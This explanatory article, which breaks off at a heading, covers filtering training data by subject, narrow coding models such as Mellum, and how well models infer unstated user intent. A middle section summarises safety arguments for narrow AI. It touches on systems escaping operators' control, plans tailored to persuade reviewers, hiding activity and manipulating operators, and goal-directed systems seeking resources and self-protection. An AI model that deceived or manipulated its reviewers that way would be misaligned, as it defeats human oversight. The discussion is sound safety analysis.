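# Removing Off-Topic Text from Training Data: Narrow Models and Their Understanding of What Users Want

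## What is filtered out of a training corpus, and what is a user's intent?

Subject filtering removes text from a language model's training data because of what the text is about. A developer who wants a model only for programming might keep code, manuals and technical forums and drop recipes, match reports and gardening advice. The result is a narrow model, one that does well on a single subject or kind of task. It may cost less to train and run than a general model trained on many subjects. It may also be worse at working out what people mean, because they tend to write short requests that leave out most of what they know about their own situation.

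Programmers argued about this online in May 2026. One wanted a model that writes code and saw no reason for it to know how to grow a potato. Another replied that a request like "Make a React app to run my coffee shop" requires knowledge of coffee shops as well as React, a JavaScript library for building web interfaces. A model trained only on React code could presumably produce buttons and forms, but its training would give it no particular basis for predicting that drinks come in sizes, that customers ask for oat milk, or that the person at the till has a queue to serve.

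Some people argued for keeping text about potatoes, because somebody may one day want software to control the watering and fertiliser on an automated potato plot, and the developer who chooses the training text cannot know that in advance. But some programmers thought a small local model would do well enough for professionals, who can name the components they want in a few lines. A model that only reads stack traces (the listing a program prints when it crashes) and fixes the bug might need very little human language. Another argument was that text only about potatoes is a small part of English, so removing it may save less than people expect. Nobody supported these claims with an experiment, but experiments could check several of them.

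### Where in training the text goes missing

A language model is first pretrained on a very large corpus, where it learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Data, Data, and Data*, a Stanford lecture on how developers collect and select training text, William Held shows how fast these corpora grew. In 2018, BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and books, which its makers considered good and did not filter. A year later, GPT-2 learned from about 10 billion tokens. Common Crawl, the open copy of the web that many developers now start from, holds about 100 trillion tokens, most of them junk.

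Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using example conversations, people's preferences between answers, or tasks with checkable results. It can use far less data than pretraining. The LIMA dataset has 1,000 hand-picked examples, and Held describes the model trained on them as surprisingly close to the best of its time. A thousand examples can teach a model little about coffee shops, so most of what it knows about them must come from pretraining.

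The remaining route is continued pretraining, in which a developer takes an existing model and continues its next-token training on a new corpus, often from one subject. If that subject is code, people will call the result a coding model, as they would a model trained only on code. But the existing model's training data included text about cafés, and the result may retain some of that information. Its performance is therefore weak evidence about how a model would perform if it had never been trained on that text.

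### How a filter works

People cannot read 100 trillion tokens, so a filter has to be automatic and use little compute. Some filters apply handwritten rules. Others use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A small model trained on Wikipedia scores each web page, and the filter drops pages whose perplexity is too high. The most useful filter for selecting by subject is a classifier, a small program that learns to sort documents into groups. Held lists Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4 among the models whose developers used classifiers to select text, though for quality rather than subject.

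The developer first has people, or a large and expensive model, label a sample of some thousands of documents as wanted or unwanted. The classifier then learns to reproduce those labels from features that are easy to compute. A bag-of-words classifier looks only at which words occur, not their order, so "array" and "compile" might raise a page's score while "soil" and "harvest" lower it. The classifier scores every document in the corpus, say from 0 to 1, and the developer discards those below a chosen threshold.

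To filter GPT-3's training data, OpenAI used the source of a text as a rough label for its quality. It treated the GPT-2 corpus as good text and Common Crawl as mostly bad, trained a bag-of-words classifier to tell them apart, and kept the Common Crawl pages that the classifier labeled as good. The GPT-2 corpus consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, so "high quality" meant roughly "similar to what Reddit users approved of".

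Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of kept documents that the developer wants, and recall is the share of wanted documents that the filter keeps. Raising the filter's threshold usually increases precision, and it either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 200,000 that would help a coding model.

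| Threshold | Documents kept | Useful documents kept | Precision | Recall | Useful documents lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 180,000 | 72% | 90% | 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 95% | 47.5% | 105,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes another 150,000 documents, 65,000 of them useless and 85,000 useful. A developer who inspects only the kept documents will be pleased with the change, since 19 in 20 are now useful, but will not see how many useful documents were removed.

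Published precision and recall figures need some care, because researchers also use these terms to measure how well a filter catches unwanted text. Recall then means the share of the unwanted text that the filter catches. The strict filter in the table catches 795,000 of the 800,000 useless documents, a recall of 99.4%, but at the same threshold it loses more than half of the useful text.

The example also assumes that somebody knows which documents are useful. In practice, a labeller answers an easier question, such as whether a page is about programming. For example, a café owner might complain on a forum that the till software cannot split a bill between two customers. A labeller could correctly mark the post as off topic, and a classifier with perfect precision and recall against those labels would discard it. Yet a model plausibly learns what a coffee shop needs from its software from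 text like this. Precision and recall measure agreement with the labels, so a developer can find out whether the post makes a better coding model only by training with it and without it.

After filtering, developers decide how often to draw on each source during training. Held treats this separately as curation, which has to balance the different abilities people expect of a model, whereas filtering sorts good text from bad. Discarding a subject is the extreme case of this choice, since a subject filter in effect sets the subject's rate to zero when a developer could have set it to 5%.

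### Low quality, off topic, dangerous

Developers remove text from training data for several reasons, which people easily confuse when they argue about "filtering". Quality filtering removes text that is badly written, repetitive or uninformative, whatever its subject. Subject filtering removes text unrelated to the model's intended work. Hazard filtering removes text, however well written, that contains knowledge the developer does not want the model to have, such as how to make a biological weapon.

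Filters with these aims can treat the same document differently. A clear, well-edited guide to growing potatoes passes a quality filter but fails a subject filter for programming, while a page of duplicated, half-broken JavaScript does the reverse. A clear laboratory protocol for culturing a dangerous pathogen also passes the quality filter. A hazard filter is designed to remove it, and a programming filter would remove it by accident, along with the rest of biology.

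Evidence about filtering for one aim therefore does not necessarily apply to another. If a model improves after its developer removes spam, that gives no reason to expect the same from removing good writing about potatoes. Even hazard filters that work are an imperfect guide to subject filters, because they are meant to remove a small region of knowledge and leave the rest intact, whereas a subject filter for a coding model removes nearly everything except one region.

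In practice, the aims get mixed, sometimes unintentionally. Held notes that GPT-2's reliance on Reddit links gave extra weight to the genres popular there, such as news. He also describes a study in which Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested a quality classifier on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and found that its scores were biased by topic, length and socioeconomic background. So a developer who has run only a quality filter has probably also filtered somewhat by subject, and a comparison between a "filtered" and an "unfiltered" corpus may be testing the effects of both.

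### What counts as intent

User intent is the result a person wants from a request, including the requirements they leave unsaid. The true requirements are everything the result must satisfy to serve its purpose, and a request that leaves some of them out is underspecified. In the coffee-shop request, the stated requirements are that the app should use React and run a coffee shop. The true requirements could fill pages, including correct tax on the receipts, a way to cancel an order, and buttons large enough for someone with wet hands.

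AI developers write a similar distinction into their own rules. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and to understand people's intentions and values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the revised document. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI means understanding what the company, the developers and the users want, and using judgment where that understanding is incomplete, rather than literal obedience.

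A model can also go wrong by inferring too much about what a user wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's passage on this. A model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases nobody foresaw, but a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI's solution is for the model to make its guesses visible. When a user compares job offers, for example, the model may assume that predictable hours still matter because the user once said so, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it.

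One example in the Spec bears on the potato argument. A user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby for under $20, and the model has access to an old order confirmation in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to raise the allergy before ordering, rather than order at once or silently pass the allergy on to the restaurant. Thezvi finds the example odd, because pad Thai normally comes with crushed peanuts and someone with that allergy would hardly ask for it. The objection is fair, but it depends on knowing what is in pad Thai, and so, to a large extent, does recognizing the danger. A model gets that general knowledge mainly from pretraining, and a filter that removes cooking text could take it away.

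Other cases in the Spec have the same structure. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check first. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, it should not check, even though the user didn't mention school in the original instruction. In another case, a user wants a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline waives it only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. The unstated requirement here is a limit on the means, which a literal reading of "by any means" would miss.

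CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares OpenAI's revised Spec to the written constitution Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models, although thezvi sees the constitution as resting more on character and virtue and the Spec more on principles and rules of action. Both documents set out aims, and OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully meet the Spec. Stating these aims also doesn't show which training text helps a model meet them.

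### The trade-off as a hypothesis

The comparison is between two models with the same size, post-training and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). One is pretrained on a corpus from which a filter has removed nearly everything except programming, and the other on a mixture of subjects. The hypothesis is that the narrow model does at least as well as the general one when a request states everything that matters, but worse when the request leaves out requirements that depend on the missing subjects. Relative to the general model, it should do worse on the coffee-shop app than on the stack trace.

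This could be false in several ways. Programmers write much of their software for shops, clinics and warehouses, and the comments, manuals and bug reports that come with it may already contain enough about those places. The general model could do worse even on vague requests, because so much of its training went to other subjects that its code does not run. Or the narrow model could do worse on every request, including the precise ones, which would point to a general weakness in language or reasoning rather than a failure to grasp intent.

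To distinguish these outcomes, researchers can give both models the same task twice, once with every requirement spelled out and once as the single line a busy café owner would type, and measure how far each model's score falls from the first version to the second. Even a high score on fully specified programming problems would not show which outcome had occurred.

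## Why train a model on only one subject?

Much of what programmers want from a model is unlike the coffee-shop request. As someone types, a code editor can send the surrounding file to a model to get the next few lines. The programmer hasn't written a request, and the code on either side of the cursor shows most of what they want. Knowing about oat milk helps little with this task, and the model's developer has good reasons to leave it out of the training data.

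### Capacity, cost and speed

A model stores what it learns in a fixed number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Training lowers the average error over the whole corpus, so a model trained on a mixed corpus uses some of that capacity to predict match reports and recipes. A very large model may have room for these and for obscure programming libraries too. A small model can't do well on everything, so a developer who knows it will only be used for code can choose to give up performance on other subjects.

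Developers want small models because they take less computation to run. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, and one with 400 billion needs a hundred times as many. Training happens once, but this computation is repeated for every query, and a code editor may send a query each time the programmer pauses. Small models can also run on more machines. At one byte per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops, so a company can use it without sending its source code to anyone else.

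A small model trained on only one subject should do better at that subject than one trained on every subject, because it can devote all of its limited capacity to it. An early success was PubMedBERT, which Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft trained from scratch in 2020 on 14 million abstracts of biomedical papers. The usual method at the time was to take the general-purpose BERT and continue its pretraining on biomedical text. PubMedBERT beat the best model made that way by about one point out of 100 on a collection of biomedical language tasks.

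Part of PubMedBERT's advantage probably came from its vocabulary. BERT's tokenizer breaks "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into four fragments, whereas one built from medical abstracts can keep the word whole. But the tasks, such as marking every disease named in a sentence, had instructions and answer formats fixed in advance, so they didn't test whether the model could work out what a user wanted.

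### A narrow coding model and its broader successor

JetBrains, which makes code editors, wanted a model for completion, or filling in code at the cursor. It tried chat models first, but JetBrains' blog post *Mellum* (2025) calls them impractical because of their cost and delay. The company then built its own model, which JetBrains' *Mellum Goes Open Source* (2025) describes as a "focal model", designed for depth in one task rather than breadth.

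Mellum is a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, nearly all of them code (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025). Its developers added Wikipedia for general knowledge and basic language, so that the model could complete comments and pieces of text inside programs. Pretraining took about two weeks on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. They aimed for the model to answer 90% of requests within half a second. In production, a request typically takes 400 milliseconds, or 700 at busy times.

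To test Mellum, JetBrains hid meaningful stretches of code in projects the model had not trained on and had several models restore the hidden code. The score is the share of suggested lines that match the original, counting from the top and stopping at the first mismatch. Pavlichenko and colleagues also used two public tests, SAFIM and HumanEval-Infilling, scored by pass@1, the share of problems a model's first attempt solves when the code is run.

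| Model | Parameters | JetBrains' test (0 to 1) | SAFIM | HumanEval-Infilling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mellum, pretrained only | 4 billion | 0.48 | 49.6% | 45.8% |
| Mellum, after post-training | 4 billion | 0.69 | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-3B | 3 billion | 0.27 | 54.7% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-5.7B | 5.7 billion | 0.62 | 59.7% | 75.5% |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Base | 8 billion | 0.45 | 60.8% | 71.3% |

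On JetBrains' own test, the finished Mellum beats models up to twice its size, but subject filtering probably explains little of that lead. Mellum was well behind DeepSeek-Coder after pretraining and caught up through post-training on realistic completions, which taught it when to stop, among other things. Pavlichenko and colleagues suspect that larger models lose points by continuing past the end of a block. The rival models are also coding models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of leaving out other subjects.

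The public tests reverse the ranking, and even the smaller Qwen model beats Mellum on both. Many SAFIM problems include a description in ordinary language. Pavlichenko and colleagues write that Mellum saw too little text to make full use of these descriptions, and that comparing it with models trained on code and text together is "not entirely fair". But that is the relevant comparison for someone who wants to describe an app in a sentence. Their explanation is only a plausible guess. Nobody trained a second Mellum on more text to check it, and the Qwen model differs from Mellum in many other ways.

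Usage data from JetBrains' editors give some idea of how making a model even smaller affects its usefulness. JetBrains also offers completion models about 40 times smaller, which run on the programmer's own machine. Among Python programmers using these, completion of all kinds supplied 25% of the characters in their code, compared with 39% among those using a cloud model similar to Mellum. In Java the gap was smaller, at 42% compared with 49%. The two groups of programmers may also differ in other ways. The 4-billion-parameter model can run locally too, and JetBrains provides a version for this, *Mellum-4b-base-gguf*.

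In 2026 JetBrains widened Mellum, which began with code completion, to handle both natural language and code (JetBrains, *Mellum2 Goes Open Source*, 2026). *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor as a general-purpose model specialized in software engineering. It has to edit and debug code, use other programs as tools, and hold long conversations with programmers. The first phase of its pretraining was 70% web and general text and 23% code, and the share of code rose to 59% in the last phase. Over the full 10.65 trillion tokens, the mix works out to about 56% web and general text, 34% code and 10% mathematics.

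The company had strong commercial reasons to keep its model narrow, yet when its next model had to handle people's requests, it used text other than code for more than half of the training. This suggests that broader text may help a model understand users, but Kojic and colleagues report no code-only version for comparison. The mixture shows what the developers judged best, and they may have wanted the extra text as much for reasoning or factual knowledge as for understanding users.

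The new design also weakens the argument from cost. Mellum 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer contains many small networks (here 64) and sends each token through only a few of them (here 8). As a result, the model has 12 billion parameters but uses only about 2.5 billion for any one token. The computation per token depends on the smaller number, so the model can hold much more knowledge without a matching rise in the cost of a query. It still needs memory for all 12 billion, however, so the case for narrowness remains stronger on a laptop than on a server.

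### Fewer abilities, fewer dangers

Some people would want narrow models even if broad ones required no extra resources. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that the best coding models also know about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis, and suggest that a model without all this might be safer. It may lack dangerous abilities, such as knowing how to make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers may find it easier to understand how it works internally or to verify that it has a desired property. A system also needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own in the world, so one with only a few should be less likely to escape its operators' control. Michaud and colleagues offer these as possibilities, and their experiments, which study how networks learn and store skills, do not test whether narrow models are safer.

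Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the danger of AI comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to prevent systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He proposes "Tool AI" instead, which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three and people can control it. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability for harm, while developers of more limited systems would be legally protected from it. If legislators adopted this policy, developers would have a financial reason to build narrow models, apart from any savings on computing.

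Subject filtering acts directly on only one of Aguirre's three properties, generality, and for a coding model it does so incompletely. It would remove most of what a model could know about pathogens, but a filter for hazardous text could do that while keeping harmless off-topic text. It would not remove the ability to find and exploit flaws in software, because that is a programming skill. It would also do little to limit the range of actions a model could take once somebody connects it to a computer, since the model could still learn from manuals and code how to rent servers, send email and move money between accounts. A model with 4 billion parameters would have just as many to inspect after its training data was filtered. The safety argument is more convincing for a model that only folds proteins or steers a car than for one that writes arbitrary programs.

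### A model taught nothing about people

For safety, the most important subject to leave out might be human beings. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant ask AI safety researchers to work more on advanced systems without "human models", meaning learned representations of what people want, what they approve of, or how they think. Their main argument is about checking a system's work.

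Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. It produces plans with sensible-looking metrics and arguments, and people decide whether to build one. If the system has knowledge of transport but not of people, a plan that looks good to reviewers is decent evidence of a good plan. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, the plan may look good because the system has fitted it to their judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares from old exam papers, whose marks are then weaker evidence of how well they know the material.

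A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a system proposes 100 transit plans, of which 20 are good, and reviewers approve 18 of the good ones and 8 of the 80 bad ones. Then 18 of the 26 approved plans are good, or 69%. A second system is no worse at designing transit, but it makes its bad plans more persuasive, so reviewers approve 48 of them along with the same 18 good ones. Now only 18 of the 66 approved plans are good, or 27%.

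Even if a system is ignorant of people, engineers who keep rebuilding it until its plans pass review may still end up selecting a version whose plans happen to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it operates only when the engineers revise the system.

Advocates of narrow training also worry about bugs. A programmer could get a sign wrong, so that the system minimizes what it should maximize, and this would be far worse in a system that pursues human preferences than in one that solves puzzles. A system that malfunctions in another way will find it easier to hide its activity or manipulate its operators if it can predict their mistakes. And if a system accurately represents the things people value and tries to protect them, outsiders can extort concessions from it by threatening those things.

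Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use, because human preferences are the main source of information about which behavior is useful. Explicit instructions usually leave out things that people care about, and nobody knows how to turn a vague task into a correct specification automatically without modeling the people who set it. In the coffee-shop example, a system that cannot represent the owner's wishes can't fill in what the owner left out, so somebody else has to write the full specification.

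Kumar and Garrabrant's argument also gives little support for training on an ordinary coding corpus. They suggest that a system should model people very well or not at all, and that developers should probably choose between the two at the start. Code contains a lot of information about people, especially in comments and bug reports. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, as Kumar and Garrabrant note. A model trained on code could plausibly learn enough about programmers to exploit their blind spots but too little about café owners to help them. For a system with no human models, they suggest training in computer-generated virtual environments instead.

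*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a concrete version of the idea, called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools (methods for examining what a network computes) to ensure that the model considers nothing outside those problems. The model might become very powerful at science while remaining much less able to deceive people.

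The filter alone would not make such a system safe. Hubinger thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably still have goals that set it against people, since resources and self-protection are useful for almost any goal. The model could also create other models, which might consider things outside the permitted subjects. Restricting a system to science could also severely limit its uses. In particular, it could not help researchers align later AI systems with human wishes, because its own safety depends on never considering people. Hubinger warns that STEM AI might therefore speed up the development of advanced AI without making it any safer.

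He counters that some scientific problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, are valuable enough to make up for the missing uses. Much of the complaint about intent doesn't apply to these problems. If a chemist can write down the target and the conditions, and a laboratory can check the answer, the model has little to infer about the chemist. Someone must still judge whether the molecule is worth making and whether the conditions capture what a patient needs. STEM AI leaves that judgment to people, which seems reasonable for drug discovery but not for a busy café.

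Another proposal is to build a system with broad knowledge but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, giving probabilities and taking no actions. It could have knowledge about people, so if asked what the café owner probably meant by "run my coffee shop", it could treat this as a factual question and list the likely requirements with its confidence in each. Developers would not have to give up this understanding for safety, but they would have to verify that a broadly knowledgeable system has no goals, which is arguably harder than verifying that a corpus contains no text about cooking.

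### General models enter specialist work

Protein design, which is close to Hubinger's own example, now allows a comparison of general and narrow models. Biologists usually design proteins with specialized models trained on protein structures and sequences and hardly any human language. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models can design new protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and code. In OpenAI's computer tests, the latest model did about as well as specialized ones, or better, on most tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* give some of the scores.

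| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialized model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build a protein around a specified structural feature | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a specified overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | about 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a whole structure from its sequence (similarity to the true structure, 0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

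GPT-6.2 produced the third result, and an unreleased internal model produced the others. In the last row, the general model lost by a wide margin on the task that made specialized protein models famous.

The laboratory results came from combining general and specialized models. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five targets. A specialized model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed amino acid sequences to produce those shapes, and other specialized models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets. Infobae notes that the original study of RFdiffusion reported higher rates, although these depend on how strictly a team screens candidates and what it counts as attachment.

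UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, stressed that specialized systems are still necessary for key stages. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects them to remain better at most individual tasks, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*. But UA.News also reports a test from early November in which the researcher Xinming Tu found that Anthropic's latest Claude models, which are general-purpose, predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than dedicated protein language models.

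Specialized and general models also differ in how scientists instruct them, which matters more for user intent. Each specialized model accepts only certain kinds of input, and OpenAI points out that adding a new kind can require new software or more training. With GPT-6.2, researchers could switch tasks by rewriting the prompt, and could mention in passing that they already knew which two atoms formed a bond. A general model can use a fact like that because it can read the sentence containing it. This makes it easier to instruct, but OpenAI's tests do not measure whether it can fill in a requirement that the scientist forgot to mention. For example, a scientist who wants a drug might easily ask only for a protein that attaches to a target. Such a protein may not change what the target does, which a drug usually has to do.

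An earlier Anthropic project suggests how much scientists may still need to spell out. In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, Horsman (2026) describes how Claude directed a range of specialized models to produce working binders for 14 of 15 targets, using 12,500 hours of H100 time. Anthropic's prompt, about 30,000 tokens long, covered which tools to use and when, how to filter the designs, which failures to look out for and which scores to trust, so Claude had little need to guess what the scientists wanted.

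## How can correct output miss what the user wanted, and how is that measured?

Anthropic wrote 30,000 tokens of instructions for its protein project, but most people write only a few sentences. The code they get back can run without errors, do everything those sentences ask for, and still be wrong. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from an online shop. Checkout keeps timing out, so the user tells a coding agent (a model that reads files, edits them and runs code in a loop) to "Add a retry module to pay again". The agent adds one, but the shop's request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the reply has failed to arrive. The new module therefore charges customers twice.

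An agent that checked the payment records before trying again could have completed the order with a single charge. The user didn't ask for this check because they didn't know they needed it.

### Failures of execution, reading and inference

The same request could have gone wrong in more ordinary ways. If the module crashed when the connection dropped, that would be a failure of execution, because the code is broken. If it showed the customer an apology instead of retrying the payment, that would be a failure of reading, because the agent missed something the user wrote. The double charge is a failure of inference, because the user never said that customers should pay only once and the agent had to infer it.

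Programmers usually test code against the request, which can catch mistakes in reading the request or carrying it out but would not catch the double charge. A test that simulates a timeout and checks whether the module attempts the payment again would pass, and so would any other test written by someone who shared the user's view of the problem. To catch the error, the tester has to learn the true requirements from somewhere other than the request.

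Filtering training data by subject could affect each kind of failure differently. A model trained only on code gets plenty of practice at writing code that runs. Its ability to understand prompts may suffer more. For example, phi-1, a small model trained on little besides code, does poorly on long or ungrammatical prompts. The coffee-shop argument, however, is mainly about inferring requirements that the owner never writes down.

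Wrong output alone often isn't enough to tell which kind of failure occurred. An agent may realize that it must not charge twice but still write a faulty check for duplicates. Comparing full and incomplete requests helps here too. If the agent succeeds once every requirement is written down, its trouble probably wasn't with writing the code.

### Perplexity as a stand-in for understanding

In 2022, researchers at Salesforce tried to measure a model's understanding from the request itself. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *CODEGEN*, used the perplexity of the prompt, reasoning that a model finds a prompt predictable when it fits what the model learned in training. For a prompt of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it:

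perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Nijkamp and colleagues had their models attempt each of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, a standard test, 200 times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. For their smallest model (350 million parameters), the average prompt perplexity was 3.78 on solved problems and 5.18 on unsolved ones. They also wrote 115 problems as a series of short steps and compared these with the same steps joined into one long prompt. With their largest model (16.1 billion parameters), splitting the prompt lowered perplexity from 10.25 to 8.05 and raised the pass rate from 38.7% to 47.3%.

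But perplexity measures how familiar the wording is. Common exercises tend to have familiar descriptions and solutions that appear often in training data, so a prompt could have low perplexity and the model could solve the problem without one causing the other. The perplexity gap also shrinks in larger models. In the largest, perplexity is 3.12 for solved problems and 3.40 for unsolved ones. Nijkamp and colleagues also found problems on which their largest model did much worse than a smaller one because it interpreted the prompt too literally. For example, the word "return" led it to define a function when the user wanted code that would run directly.

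Perplexity is even less useful for requirements the user leaves out, because it is computed only from the words in the prompt. Adding "and never charge an order twice" to the payment request makes the intent clearer but could easily raise the prompt's perplexity.

### What beginners leave out

A more direct approach is to collect requests from people who aren't experts and test the resulting code. *STUDENTEVAL* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) recruited 80 university students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw the name and inputs of a function, along with a few examples of what it should return, and described the function in English. OpenAI's Codex model wrote code from the description, without seeing the examples, and the students could revise their descriptions if the code failed. The students wrote 1,749 prompts for 48 problems. On the first try, 187 prompts worked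 and 450 failed, even though Codex had solved every problem from an expert's description.

Many students and teachers blamed vocabulary, since beginners don't describe code the way programmers do. Another possible explanation was that the students left out information the model needed. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested both explanations on the same prompts.

To test the effect of vocabulary, the researchers replaced technical terms in prompts with other words that students use, such as "whole numbers" for "integers", and had two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 write code from the original and altered prompts. Some loose terms made the results worse, such as "set" for a list, which is a different data type in Python. But replacing students' loose terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the results.

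To measure missing information, experts listed the facts each problem required and marked which ones the students had included. Final prompts that contained every fact succeeded 86% of the time, while those missing at least one succeeded 40% of the time. Many students kept changing the wording without adding information. Students who got stuck going back and forth between the same wrong results eventually succeeded in 30% of cases, compared with 72% for everyone else.

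The result on vocabulary comes from an experiment, but the result on missing facts is a correlation, and students who forget a fact may also explain the rest less clearly. Still, missing information looks like the main cause of failure, because students who got unstuck usually did so by adding it.

One of the problems was to write a function that calculates a grocery bill, including sales tax. A student correctly explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add the results and apply the tax. For groceries costing 14.43 at 7% tax, this gives 15.4401, but the test expected 15.44. The code passed after the student added an instruction to round to two decimal places. A cashier would have rounded to the nearest cent without being told, and the function name `total_bill` and the input name `sales_tax` strongly suggested that the numbers were money. Lucchetti and colleagues count this as information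 missing from the prompt, but the model also failed to infer that it should round.

### The same task with a full and a partial instruction

Liu and colleagues set out to measure such failures of inference, and define the ideas formally. A task has a set of true requirements, R = {r₁, …, rₙ}. Each rᵢ is a test that gives 1 if the finished project x meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is their product:

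U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

A single unmet requirement makes the outcome U equal 0. In the payment example, r₁ could be that the shop retries a failed payment, and r₂ that the customer pays exactly once. The simple retry module has r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, so U = 0.

The stated requirements, R̃, reflect what the user currently knows. The inferred requirements, R̂, are the agent's estimate of R. An agent that follows instructions literally keeps R̂ equal to R̃, so it learns about a missing requirement only after the user sees something go wrong and complains. An agent can also bring R̂ closer to R on its own by reading the project's files and running experiments. Liu and colleagues call an agent "outcome aligned" if it reaches U = 1 while the stated requirements are still incomplete.

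The TiGanEval benchmark has 40 tasks in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five true requirements, which the agent can discover from the project's code, its records or an experiment it can run. The first instruction for each task has a full version that lists all five requirements and a partial version that covers at most two. In 39% of tasks, the partial version covers none.

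Another model plays the user. After a failed submission, it learns of one visible consequence, such as a customer paying twice, and complains about it. Agents get four submissions with the partial instruction and one with the full instruction. The table gives the share of tasks on which each of the eight strongest models tested met all five requirements.

| Model | Full instruction | Partial, first submission | Partial, fourth submission |
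| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% |

On the first submission, each model scores between 53 and 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full list. An inability to do the work can't explain the drop, because the same models usually succeed when they have the full list. None of them catches up after three rounds of complaints. Liu and colleagues did not test OpenAI's GPT-6 or any of Anthropic's Claude models, so other systems may do better.

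The size of the loss partly reflects the task design, since each partial instruction leaves out at least three of the five requirements. Everyday requests may leave out fewer.

Agents in the partial condition already had some help from their prompt, which told them to investigate the project and to treat the user's messages as evidence that might be incomplete or wrong about causes. On their first submission, they met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements than agents whose prompt told them to treat the user's words as the complete specification. But the second prompt also told agents to leave other problems alone, even if fixing them would improve the project. Few people would tell a coding agent to do that, so the benefit over an ordinary prompt is probably smaller.

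Liu and colleagues also had three of the models investigate and write a plan before editing anything. This did not raise any model's success rate, and the share of requirements that Kimi-K3 met fell from 68.8% to 55.3%. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

### Why the agents failed

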